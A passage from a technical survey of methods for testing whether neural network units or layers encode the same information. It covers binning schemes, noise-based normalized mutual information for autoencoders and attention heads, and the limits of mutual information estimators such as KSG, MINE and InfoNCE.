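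Differences in scale have a similar effect if both units use bins of the same absolute width. If Y = 8X, each bin of X corresponds to eight bins of Y, so D is 3 bits. Fitting the bins to each unit's own range removes this effect for linear recodings but not for the cube.

Bian and Bollt consider the dependence on slope useful because they want to measure how much a map blurs its input. Their standard example multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by d and keeps only the fractional part. With L bins, where L is larger than d, the binned mutual information is ln L − ln d, so it falls as the map mixes more. They conjecture a general formula for maps with a slope of at least 1, in which the average logarithm of the slope replaces ln d. The formula fails for a constant shift that is not a whole number of bins. The slope is 1, so the formula gives ln L, but the shift splits every bin between two others,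 which lowers the mutual information. For a test of equivalence, the dependence on slope is a defect, because slope also affects the result for invertible maps, which lose no information.

### Quantile bins

Quantile bins each hold the same number of inputs. An increasing function preserves the order of the inputs, so the lowest quarter of X is also the lowest quarter of X cubed. A decreasing function reverses the order, which only relabels the bins. Quantile bins therefore give D = 0 for every increasing or decreasing recoding. This covers all continuous invertible recodings of a single neuron whose values fill an interval, because a continuous function that switches between increasing and decreasing takes some value twice and so can't be inverted.

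Other recodings still cause errors. If X is uniform on [0,1) and Y is X + 1/8, wrapped around at 1, the map from X to Y is invertible, but with four bins it shifts every value by half a bin. Each bin of X then splits evenly between two bins of Y, so D is 2 bits and the Rajski distance is 0.67.

Rotating the activations of a pair of neurons causes the same problem. Suppose two neurons have independent Gaussian activations with equal variance, and a second pair has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees. With two quantile bins per neuron, each pair divides the plane into four quadrants, but the second pair's bin boundaries cut each of the first pair's quadrants in half. D is again 2 bits, even though rotating the second pair's activations back recovers the first pair's exactly.

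Quantile bins also can't divide a rectified neuron's activations into four equal groups if the neuron is zero on 60% of inputs. And they give a neuron that barely varies the same 2 bits as one that varies widely, so the resolution no longer corresponds to any size of difference that later neurons might respond to.

After binning, a distance of zero is also weaker evidence that two units encode the same information. With four quantile bins, two units can agree on which quarter each input belongs to and still order the inputs within each quarter differently. They are equivalent at a resolution of four quantiles, and a claim of equivalence should state that resolution.

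*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces fixed bins with a measurement that adapts to the activations. Lorenzen and colleagues agree that adaptive binning is less prone to errors from a badly chosen number of bins, but object that it is still an estimate and has the same underlying problem.

### Quantized networks

Lorenzen and colleagues instead change the network so that its activations take few distinct values. After each layer, they round every activation to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced levels between the layer's minimum and maximum, and pass only the rounded values to the next layer. They also do this during training, whereas rounding a trained network's activations only for the measurement would be ordinary binning.

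In such a network, the entropies and the distance D are exact for the data set. If rounding makes two units lose information relative to each other, later layers lose it too, so the loss is not an artifact. Lorenzen and colleagues applied the method to the compression dispute and found compression in the output layer in every experiment. Among hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh neurons, and none did with rectified neurons, so both sides of the dispute had reported real effects.

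The method tests equivalence only in the quantized network, and a full-precision network trained on the same task may use finer differences between activations. Measured information can also stay at its maximum in wide layers. Lorenzen and colleagues report that larger networks lost no information even at low precision, because each input still produced a distinct pattern in layers with many neurons.

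### A tolerance, and an experiment that used one

With a tolerance, two activations count as the same if they are close enough. This needs no bin edges, but closeness is not transitive. With a tolerance of 1, 0 matches 0.8 and 0.8 matches 1.6, but 0 does not match 1.6. The researcher needs another rule to turn matches into groups before computing an entropy, and the result still depends on the scale of the unit's activations.

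A team of three used a tolerance in a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. John Wentworth, who ran the sprint, had asked for a precise version of the idea that training favours networks that compress their data. As one part of this, the team studied what it means for two networks to do the same thing internally. They reasoned that networks doing the same computation should pass through matching states, and that mutual information between layers would reveal a bijection between those states.

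They trained 20 networks on each of two functions of a 5-bit input. The simple function returned the first bit, and the complex one returned a fixed bit chosen at random for each input. They counted two activation vectors as equal if their mean absolute difference per entry was at most 10⁻⁵. For each pair of layers, they computed an "information ratio", the mutual information divided by the joint entropy. This is one minus the Rajski distance, so a ratio of 1 means the layers are recoding-equivalent at that tolerance.

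The team expected networks trained on the random function to have more similar layers than networks trained to copy one bit, because the random function requires memorizing a table, while there are many ways to copy a bit. In the final layers, the minimum shared information was slightly higher for the random function, as expected. But the plots for the random function were messier, and the team could not tell whether the evidence supported their prediction. They concluded that the results counted somewhat against their theory and probably more against their experiment.

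Their own criticisms were mostly about method. They tested a proxy for the theory with a proxy for the result, and did not work out beforehand what each outcome would imply. They chose thresholds more or less arbitrarily, such as how low the training loss must be to count as zero. One member wrote that they did not understand the effects of the tolerance or how many runs they needed. They were also dissatisfied with their score for whole networks, the average ratio over all pairs of layers, because a network can score higher against another network than against itself. For example, a network whose three layers carry 5, 5 and 1 bits scores 0.64 against itself, but 0.73 against a network whose layers all carry 5 bits.

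The design also uses only five input bits, which allow 32 inputs, so no layer can carry more than 5 bits about them. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, a layer will often separate all 32, and any two layers that do so have a ratio of exactly 1, whatever they compute. The ratio can be lower only if at least one layer merges some inputs. A network that copies one bit can merge many more inputs than one that has memorized a random table, so the random function would show higher shared information even if the networks' computations had nothing in common.

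### Attention heads that share 6.215 nats

The same ceiling probably explains a result in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026), which measured the mutual information between attention heads in several language models. In the first layer of BERT, an early text-encoding model, nearly every pair of heads scored 6.215, with small variations such as 6.204. Bouchaffra interprets these scores as high redundancy among the heads and attributes the variations to sampling noise.

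The measurements used 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each example, Bouchaffra reduced a head's output to the sequence of positions that received its greatest attention. Each sequence spans a whole problem, so two different problems will almost never produce the same one. If all 500 sequences are distinct for every head, each head has an entropy of ln 500, which is 6.215, and each pair of heads has a joint entropy of ln 500. Every pair then has a mutual information of 6.215, whether the two heads' attention patterns are identical or unrelated.

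The smaller values fit this explanation too. If a head gives the same sequence on two of the 500 problems, its entropy and its mutual information with any head whose sequences are all distinct both drop by 0.0028 nats. Four such repeats lower the mutual information to 6.204 nats.

In the first layer of GPT-2, pairwise values range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and Bouchaffra notes that head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. This range is expected, because a head with an entropy of 5.4 shares all of it with any head at the ceiling. Bouchaffra also reports a score of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 together and interprets the negative sign as redundancy among the three. But when heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling, the formula for this score reduces to minus the entropy of head 1, so the score would be negative however the heads were related.

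Bouchaffra used these values to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing 20% of them raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when he removed heads at random. In a layer near the ceiling, the removal score mainly ranks heads by their own entropy, so the experiment suggests that heads with less varied attention are safer to remove, not that the remaining heads hold copies of the removed heads' information.

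Suppose we shuffle the data, matching one head's sequence on each problem with the other head's sequence on a different, randomly chosen problem. This removes any real relation between the heads, but the score stays at its ceiling of 6.215 as long as the sequences are all distinct.

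## Comparing units as noisy channels

Adding random noise to a unit's activation limits its resolution without requiring bin edges. If the noise changes on every run, two inputs with nearly equal activations produce overlapping ranges of outputs, so a single output is often not enough to tell which input produced it. Inputs with very different activations remain easy to tell apart. With Gaussian noise, the mutual information between input and unit is also finite, so we can compute ratios and distances again.

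Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett base a comparison on this idea in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*. Their main examples are variational autoencoders, which are noisy by design. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and reconstructs the image from them. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent dimension. The decoder receives a random draw from that distribution instead of the exact mean.

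### Soft clusterings

Let X now stand for the input, drawn from a data set, and let U and V be two noisy units. A noise-free unit with finitely many values puts each input in exactly one group, whereas a noisy unit gives each input a distribution over outputs, p(u|x). Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett treat each output u as a cluster and the density p(u|x) as the degree to which x belongs to it. In this soft clustering, two inputs can be fully distinguishable, indistinguishable or anything in between, depending on how much their distributions overlap.

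This description doesn't require U and V to have the same number of dimensions or the same kind of output. A researcher can compare a ten-dimensional latent space with a single dimension, or with a set of human labels, which is a clustering with no overlap.

### Why entropy is the wrong normalizer

Noise breaks the earlier formula for NMI, which normalizes by the two units' entropies, because a noisy unit's entropy has two parts:

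H(U) = I(X;U) + H(U|X).

A noisy unit's entropy is the sum of its information about the input and the randomness that remains when the input is fixed. Another unit can share that randomness only if the two have a common source of noise.

Suppose the input contains a fair bit, and U reports that bit but gets it wrong 10% of the time. A second unit V does exactly the same, with errors of its own. The two units treat every input identically, so a sensible score should call them a perfect match. They disagree on 18% of runs, however, and share only 0.32 bits. The score depends on what takes the place of H(U) in the formulas for NMI and VI:

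| Normalizer | Value in bits | NMI of U and V | VI of U and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(U) | 1 | 0.32 | 1.36 |
| I(X;U) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| I(U;U′) | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, U′ is a second reading of U, which means the unit's output when the network runs again on the same input with fresh noise. The choice of I(U;U′) is the only one that works in general. If V responds to every input with the same distribution as U, then the pair (U,V) has the same joint distribution as the pair (U,U′), so I(U;V) = I(U;U′). For NMI to equal 1 in every such case, the normalizer has to be I(U;U′). The generalized measures are therefore

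NMI(U,V) = I(U;V) / √(I(U;U′) I(V;V′)),

VI(U,V) = I(U;U′) + I(V;V′) − 2I(U;V).

Without noise, the second reading always repeats the first, so I(U;U′) equals H(U) and both formulas reduce to the earlier ones for units with few states. Replacing H(U) with I(U;U′) also avoids differential entropy, which depends on a unit's scale.

Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett showed what goes wrong without a normalizer. They trained many small autoencoders on points around a circle. Each had only one latent dimension, so it had to cut the circle somewhere, which put some neighbouring points far apart. They then adjusted the positions of points in a new two-dimensional space to make that space as similar as possible to the whole set of latent spaces. When they maximized the average NMI, or a similarity based on VI, the points reproduced the circle more faithfully as they added more autoencoders. When they maximized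 the average I(U;V) alone, the points scattered until none overlapped, because a unit that separates every input shares as much information as possible with any other unit.

### What the generalized measures lose

The generalized VI no longer satisfies the triangle inequality. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett prove this with four equally likely inputs, and two fair bits b1 and b2 are enough to reproduce their numbers. Let U report b1 and W report b2, both without noise. On each run, V outputs either b1 or b2 with equal probability, together with a label for which bit it is. V shares 0.5 bits with U, 0.5 bits with W and 0.5 bits with a second reading of itself. So

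VI(U,V) = 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 bits,

and VI(V,W) is also 0.5 bits. But U and W are independent, so VI(U,W) is 2 bits, twice the sum of the two steps. A researcher with noisy units therefore can't bound the distance between the first and last snapshots of a neuron by adding up the distances between successive ones. Each pair needs its own measurement.

Lopsided noise can also push NMI above 1, although Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, describes it as running from 0 for no shared information to 1 for identical treatment of the data. Let X be a fair bit. U outputs 1 half the time when X is 1 and never when X is 0, while V outputs 1 half the time when X is 0 and never when X is 1. The two units never output 1 together, which makes them more informative about each other than either is about a second reading of itself. I(U;V) is 0.123 bits, while I(U;U′)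 and I(V;V′) are both 0.074 bits. NMI is then 1.66, and VI is −0.10 bits.

Two units can also have an NMI of exactly 1 without encoding the same information. Suppose V also carries a noisy reading of an unrelated bit, just clear enough to add 0.13 bits to I(V;V′). NMI drops to 1, even though V now has information that U lacks. The problem doesn't arise when two units each add Gaussian noise to a multiple of the same Gaussian signal, because their NMI never exceeds 1 and reaches 1 only if both have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

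### Estimating the information from known noise

Computing I(U;V) directly would require the joint distribution of two continuous outputs. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett avoid this by measuring only information about the input. If U and V have separate sources of noise, then they are independent once the input is fixed, and

I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V).

The same reasoning gives I(U;U′) = 2I(X;U) − I(X;U,U′). Every term now involves p(u|x) or p(v|x), which the encoder supplies. The identity fails if one unit takes the other's noisy output as input, because the units then share some noise and the formula leaves out the information they share through that noise.

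The slower and more accurate of their two methods is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws:

1. Draw an input x from the data set, and then an output u from p(u|x).
2. Compute the density of u under p(u|x), and its average density under the distributions of all L inputs in the data set. This average is called the aggregated posterior.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second, and average it over many draws.

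In symbols,

I(X;U) = E[ log₂ ( p(u|x) / ( (1/L) Σᵢ p(u|xᵢ) ) ) ].

The main text of the 2025 paper omits the factor 1/L, which Murphy's later paper includes. Without it, every estimate would be too low by log₂ L, or about 14 bits for a data set of 18,000 images, and none could be positive. For two units, the density of the pair (u,v) given x is the product of the two separate densities.

With 60,000 to 200,000 draws, Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett got standard errors of about 0.01 bits or less. Step 2 takes the most computation because it goes through the whole data set for every draw. They found that using half the data set gave much the same answer, but that estimates usually got worse when they used a tenth or less.

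### The Bhattacharyya fingerprint

Their faster method needs only a measure of overlap between pairs of inputs. The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions p and q is

BC(p,q) = ∫ √(p(u) q(u)) du.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, it is 0.88 when their means are one standard deviation apart, 0.14 at four and 0.0003 at eight. Noise therefore acts as a resolution, because differences between means well below the noise level barely lower the coefficient, while differences several times larger than the noise bring it close to 0.

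To fingerprint a unit, a researcher picks N inputs at random and computes the coefficient for every pair, which gives an N × N matrix. A lower bound on the unit's information follows from the matrix:

I(X;U) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ ( (1/N) Σⱼ BCᵢⱼ ).

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017) derived the general form of this bound in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*. The 2025 paper's main text omits the leading minus sign, but its appendix correctly includes it. Each coefficient lies between 0 and 1, so each row's average is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. Without the minus sign, the right-hand side could never be positive, and the bound would be uninformative.

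We can check the formula on a noise-free unit that sorts the inputs into four equal groups. Each row of its matrix has ones for the inputs in the same group and zeros elsewhere, so each row averages 1/4 and the formula gives the correct value, 2 bits. Kolchinsky and Tracey show that the bound is exact whenever the distributions form well-separated clusters like these.

The matrix for two units together is the elementwise product of their separate matrices, and the matrix for two readings of one unit is the elementwise square of that unit's matrix. A researcher can therefore run each model once, save the matrices, and use them for every later comparison. However, the estimate of I(U;V) adds two lower bounds and subtracts a third, so it may be too high or too low.

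Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett tested both methods on nine artificial spaces, each of which encoded 64 data points in one or two dimensions. The fingerprints gave nearly the same NMI and VI as Monte Carlo and were about 100 times faster. As a separate check, they trained a classifier to predict the data point from a noisy output. Its errors followed the pattern of overlaps in the matrices, which suggests that the fingerprint measures what a later network could distinguish. NMI and VI also detected the similarity between three spaces whose points lay along differently shaped curves. Stochastic shape metrics, an earlier method that aligns spaces by fixed transformations such as rotations, did not detect this similarity.

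The fingerprint can't measure more than log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs. If a unit separates all N inputs, its matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two such matrices gives the same matrix, so any two units that reach this limit get an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0. The attention heads with 6.215 nats produced this same false match. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett therefore recommend fingerprints for units that carry only a few bits.

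Monte Carlo estimates have a higher ceiling, the logarithm of the data set's size, but noisy units can reach that too. On cars3d, which has almost 18,000 images of cars in different poses, most ten-dimensional latent spaces separated every image. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett call these spaces trivially similar.

### Fifty autoencoders with ten dimensions each

Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett used the fingerprints mainly to find out whether networks trained from different random starting points divide information among their latent dimensions in the same way. They compared β-VAEs, which are variational autoencoders trained with a penalty, weighted by β, on the information in the latent dimensions. For each setting, they took 50 models with 10 latent dimensions each, for a total of 500 units. They fingerprinted every unit with 1,000 images, dropped units that carried less than 0.01 bits, computed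 the NMI of every remaining pair, and ran a clustering algorithm that places similar units next to each other. Groups of matching units then appear as blocks along the diagonal of the NMI table.

The results on dsprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation, depended strongly on β. At β = 4, more dimensions carried information, but the table had little structure apart from one group that encoded size. At β = 16, the table had clear blocks for horizontal position, vertical position and size, which means that each of these was repeatedly encoded in a single dimension.

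On cars3d at β = 16, the units fell into seven recurring groups, which did not match the data set's labels for the car and the camera's position. Three of the groups mixed information about the camera with information about the car, consistently across the models. Scoring each unit against the labels would have shown that these units were mixed, but not that the same mixtures recurred across models.

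The same data set shows why comparing amounts of information is not enough. At β = 1 and β = 2, the amount of information that dimensions shared with the labels was fairly consistent across models, but the direct comparison found no consistent groups.

Other training methods produced recognizable versions of the seven fragments. One fragment in the β-VAEs combined a car's colour with the tint of its windows, while two other kinds of autoencoder put these in separate dimensions. On celebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one fragment about background colour recurred very consistently, but different models divided most of the remaining information differently.

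Models whose individual dimensions differed could still hold similar information overall. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett compared the full latent spaces of five models per setting and found them largely consistent, even on photographs of toys, where no space captured more than about 80% of the available information. So two layers can encode similar information as a whole even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

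NMI was more useful for single dimensions and VI for full spaces. As with noise-free units, VI made weak dimensions look alike, and NMI became unreliable when the units carried very little information.

### Attention heads that pay for information

Murphy applied the comparison to attention heads in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate vector for each patch, which it updates at each layer. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between patches. His network had 12 layers with 3 heads each, and he trained it to sort images into 100 classes.

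A bottleneck follows each of the 36 heads. A small encoder turns the head's output into a Gaussian distribution, and a decoder converts a random draw from it into the patch's update. Training penalizes each update more the further its distribution is from a standard Gaussian. The average penalty is an upper bound on the information sent through the bottleneck. The weight β sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

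A head counted as active if it sent more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch in the validation images. Only one head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The single head at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that were part of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of one patch from each of 1,024 images at 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image. The more copies he added, the further the head's output for the original patch shifted, consistently across very different patches.

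He then used the generalized NMI to look for the same information in other models. The active heads in three networks trained at β = 10 from different random seeds agreed closely. One head at β = 4 and one at β = 1 matched the original less closely. The β = 1 head is in the seventh layer, while the original is in the last. He found few strong matches between the four active heads at β = 4 and the fourteen at β = 1.

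The pasting test gives some independent support for these scores. The head at β = 4 that matched the original by NMI also responded to pasted copies, while another head at β = 4 had a low NMI with it and showed no systematic response. *Transformers as Communication Systems* applies the same kind of bottleneck to both classifiers and networks that learn without labels.

### The noise level is a choice

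Most networks have no noise, so researchers have to add some to use these measures. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* recommends this as the simplest way to avoid infinite mutual information. But the result depends on how large the noise is compared with each unit's activations.

Let X be a noise-free activation with a standard Gaussian distribution, and let

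U = X + noise and V = 10X + noise,

where both noises are independent Gaussians with the same variance. Before the noise, one unit is just ten times the other, so they are recoding-equivalent. In bits, the measures give:

| Noise variance | I(U;U′) | I(V;V′) | I(U;V) | NMI | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 2.83 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 2.05 |
| 0.01 | 2.83 | 6.14 | 3.32 | 0.80 | 2.33 |
| 0.0001 | 6.14 | 9.47 | 6.64 | 0.87 | 2.34 |

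At a noise variance of 0.01, NMI is 0.80 and VI is 2.33 bits. Reducing the noise further doesn't bring the units closer together. VI settles at about 2.34 bits, and NMI slowly approaches 1 only because both units' information keeps growing. Narrowing equal-width bins had the same effect.

If V's noise also has ten times the standard deviation of U's, then V has the same distribution as ten times U, and NMI is 1. The researcher can therefore get either answer for the same two units by choosing the noise.

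### Noise during training

Suppose instead that the network had this noise throughout training, and that later layers receive only the noisy values. The factor of ten is then a real difference between the units. At a variance of 0.01, U carries 3.3 bits about X and V carries 6.6. A later layer can't make U as precise as V by multiplying it by ten, because that multiplies the noise too. The NMI of 0.80 correctly reflects this difference in precision.

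In a network trained without noise, the next layer receives the exact value of U and can multiply it by ten without losing information. Noise that a researcher adds after training may hide differences that the network uses, or preserve differences that it doesn't use. Murphy similarly objects that adding bottlenecks to a trained network tests it under disturbances that were absent from its training.

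In his own bottlenecks, the encoder learns how much noise to use for each update instead of using a fixed level. Training penalises precision, so it favours precision only where the improvement in classification outweighs the penalty. Researchers still have to choose β, and that choice strongly affected the number of active heads in his experiment.

A comparison in a noisy network also applies only to that network. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and colleagues found experimentally that their noisy networks were reasonable stand-ins for the deterministic ones used in practice. But this doesn't guarantee that two particular heads that match in a noisy network would also match in the deterministic version.

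Training with noise takes a lot of computation. Murphy trained a separate network for each value of β, each for 1,000 passes through the training images. The networks that are easiest to study are also less accurate. A version with no attention classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified network. Sending about one nat for every ten patches raised the 69.2% by one or two percentage points, and one nat per patch added about two more. Even with β set to zero, the bottlenecked networks were up to about one point less accurate than the unmodified one.

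Someone who studies a large finished model usually can't retrain it this way, but they can repeat the comparison at several noise levels, with noise proportional to each unit's spread. The units U and V described above would then have an NMI of 1. A unit and its cube would still have an NMI below 1, as they did with equal-width bins fitted to each unit's range.

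## Estimating shared information in many dimensions

The noise-based measures require the distribution of a unit's output for each input. For most units, researchers have only one pair of activations per input and must estimate the mutual information from these samples. Two units are equivalent at a given resolution only if their mutual information equals the entropy of each, so the estimate must be accurate when dependence is strongest. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, point out that most work on estimators has aimed at detecting whether variables are independent. An estimator can be good at detecting independence but still unable to show that two units share 9.9 of their 10 bits.

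Errors in estimating I(X;Y) are also doubled in D, because D = H(X) + H(Y) − 2I(X;Y). If two equivalent units share 10 bits and the estimate is 8, D comes out at 4 bits instead of 0, and the units look different. An overestimate can make different units look equivalent, so a researcher who claims equivalence needs a lower bound on the mutual information. If the entropies are known, this gives an upper bound on D.

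### Counting, and its bias

The plug-in estimate puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, as in the tables of counts for units with few states. It assumes that the sample is large enough to fill the table. In a finite sample, even independent units look slightly related, because some pairs of values occur together more often than they should by chance. If the units take K and L values and most cells of the table hold several inputs, the plug-in estimate for independent units averages about

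(K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

This follows from the standard likelihood-ratio test of independence. The test statistic is 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and it averages (K − 1)(L − 1) when the units are independent. For two units with 32 values each and 10,000 inputs, the bias is only 0.07 bits.

The bias becomes severe when a unit consists of several neurons. Suppose two independent units each have five independent neurons, with four quantile bins per neuron. Each unit then has 1,024 possible values, and the joint table has over a million cells. On 10,000 inputs, nearly every input produces a new pair of values, so the estimated joint entropy is 13.3 bits, while the estimated entropy of each unit is 9.9 bits. The units seem to share 6.6 bits, although they share none. This is a milder form of the problem that made every pair of units with distinct values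 look equivalent. Truly equivalent units have a plug-in distance of zero in every sample, so counting can produce false matches but can't miss true ones.

Guaranteeing the accuracy of an estimate takes a lot of data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size that is always enough for a confidence interval of a chosen width, and this size grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. For two units with 32 values each, the formula gives about 2.7 million inputs to estimate the mutual information to within half a bit with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but each added unit multiplies the number of cells. Researchers who record from living neurons have the same problem, and *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) overcomes this limit of direct counting by assuming conditional independence.

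### Nearest neighbours

The KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in 2004, uses distances between inputs instead of bins. For two units X and Y, it works as follows.

1. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours in the joint space. The distance between two inputs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y.
2. Draw the smallest rectangle, centred on the input, that contains these neighbours.
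3. Count the inputs that fall within the rectangle's width in X, whatever their value of Y, and call this number a. Count those within its height in Y and call this b.
4. Average over all inputs:

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − 1/k − average of [ψ(a) + ψ(b)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. If the units are independent, many inputs are close in X but far apart in Y, so a and b are much larger than k and the estimate is near zero. If each unit determines the other smoothly, inputs close in one are close in the other, so a and b are about k.

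Since neither count can be smaller than k, the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k. With 10,000 inputs and k = 3, the limit is 11.5 bits. The estimate is still informative for single neurons. If X is uniform on [−1,1], KSG gives about 11.5 bits for X against X cubed, but about 10.5 for X against |X|, because inputs with the opposite sign are also close in |X|. The true mutual information is infinite in both cases, but the one-bit gap correctly reflects the loss of the sign in |X|.

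Gao and colleagues use the ceiling to prove that the number of samples KSG needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information. With k = 1, KSG needs at least about 950,000 samples to estimate a true value of 20 bits to within 0.1 nats. In their experiments, it needed more samples than the theorem's minimum, and the number grew at the same exponential rate.

They trace the failure to an assumption that the data are spread evenly inside each rectangle. When two units are almost functions of each other, the points lie close to a line through the rectangle. Their correction uses principal component analysis to fit a smaller, rotated rectangle around the neighbours, then adds the average logarithm of the ratio of the old area to the new one. N does not cap how large the corrected estimate can get. In tests on noisy functions with 5,000 samples and k = 5, it kept rising as the noise shrank,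 while KSG levelled off.

The correction assumes that the relationship is locally straight, rather than that the points are locally spread evenly. A handful of points from an evenly filled rectangle will also fit into a tighter one by chance, so the method applies the correction only when the area shrinks by more than a set factor. A follow-up paper, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), states that this threshold was tuned heuristically and that the estimator had no theoretical guarantees.

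### MINE and the rare pairs

Neural estimators train a network to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. A matched pair holds the values of X and Y on the same input, and a mismatched pair takes them from two different inputs. The network, called a critic, gives each pair a score T(x,y). MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains the critic to maximize

average of T over matched pairs − ln(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

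If the averages are exact, this value never exceeds the mutual information. The two are equal when the critic T is the logarithm of the ratio of how often a pair occurs matched to how often it occurs mismatched. The method assumes that the critic can learn this ratio and that the sample averages are close to the true ones.

The second average is hard to estimate because it depends on rare pairs. If two equivalent units have 1,024 equally common values, a mismatched pair agrees by chance once in 1,024 times. The ideal critic gives such a pair a score T of ln 1,024, so e^T is 1,024, and these pairs make up the entire average. For units with 20 bits, only about one mismatched pair in a million agrees. If the sample contains no such pairs, training can raise the critic's scores for matched pairs without any penalty, and the estimate grows far above the true value.

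A variant called SMILE reduces the fluctuations by clipping the scores before exponentiating them, but it can still overestimate the shared information. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested it on 500-dimensional variables that shared 8 bits, and its estimates rose well above 8 bits as the sample grew.

### InfoNCE and the batch size

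InfoNCE is another neural estimator, from work by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals in 2018. It takes a batch of B inputs and asks, for each value of X, which of the B values of Y belongs to it. The estimate is

average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/B) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ].

The sum in the denominator includes the correct match, j = i, so it is at least as large as the numerator. The fraction therefore can't exceed B. With 1,024 inputs per batch, the estimate is at most 10 bits, even if the critic picks the right match every time. For two equivalent units with 13 bits each, the estimated distance would be 6 bits.

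InfoNCE's estimates are capped but stable. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that they fluctuated less than SMILE's and, with batches of 128, levelled off near 7 bits, the maximum the formula gives for that batch size. An estimate below the ceiling may mean that the units share less information, that the critic is too simple, or that training stopped too early. An estimate at the ceiling, on inputs the critic has not trained on, is good evidence that the units share at least that much information.

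Larger batches raise the largest possible estimate slowly, since each extra bit requires doubling the batch size. Computation grows faster, because a batch of B inputs contains B² pairs to score. A separable critic reduces this work by converting each unit's response to each input into a vector once, then scoring each pair by the dot product of its two vectors, but this limits the kinds of dependence it can easily represent.

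### How much a sample can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that no method can avoid these ceilings if it gives a high-confidence lower bound without assumptions about the distribution.

Their simplest argument covers methods that, like MINE, compare matched pairs with a sample of mismatched ones. Suppose we draw N mismatched pairs independently.

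1. Imagine a second distribution that is nearly the same, except that one draw in N secretly comes from the matched pairs.
2. In this second distribution, a pair that occurs among the matched ones is at most N times rarer than it is there. The divergence between the two, which plays the role of mutual information here, is therefore at most ln N.
3. With probability at least 1/4, a sample of N draws contains none of the secret pairs, so it looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution.
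4. A method that is almost always right can't report more than ln N for the second distribution. Since it often can't tell the two apart, it can rarely report more than ln N for the original.

Certifying 20 shared bits in this way therefore takes at least 2²⁰ draws, or about a million. The argument holds even if the researcher knows the distribution of matched pairs perfectly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the argument for samples of both matched and unmatched pairs.

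The general theorem is weaker but covers every method based on N paired samples. Under it, a lower bound with 99% confidence will rarely exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. The factor of two comes from the birthday problem. If N draws contain no repeats, there are probably at least on the order of N² possible values, but you can't tell from the sample whether there are many more. For 20 bits, the theorem rules out only samples of fewer than about 85 inputs. A method could therefore exist that needs far fewer than a million inputs, but KSG and InfoNCE can't reach 20 bits with so few.

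McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which claimed that the required sample size grows only polynomially. The proof misapplied a standard inequality, and the corrected bound is exponential in the range of the critic's scores.

Assumptions can get around these limits. If two neurons have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, their mutual information I is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and a modest sample gives ρ quite accurately. But small errors in ρ then limit the estimate. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula multiplies these errors by about e^(2I). At a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶, where the gap from 1 is not far above the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, the formula gives 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits. The paper's estimates for low-dimensional data levelled off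 near this value.

McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the entropies H(X) and H(X|Y) separately, by training models to predict X without and with Y, then subtracting the second estimate from the first. Each model's error gives an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the shared information. The method can produce large estimates, but it can't guarantee that X and Y share that much information.

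### Tests with known answers

To test estimators, researchers need data whose mutual information they know. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, produce such data by drawing X and Y from a simple distribution and then recoding each with an invertible function. This recoding doesn't change the true mutual information, so the benchmark also tests whether the estimates stay the same.

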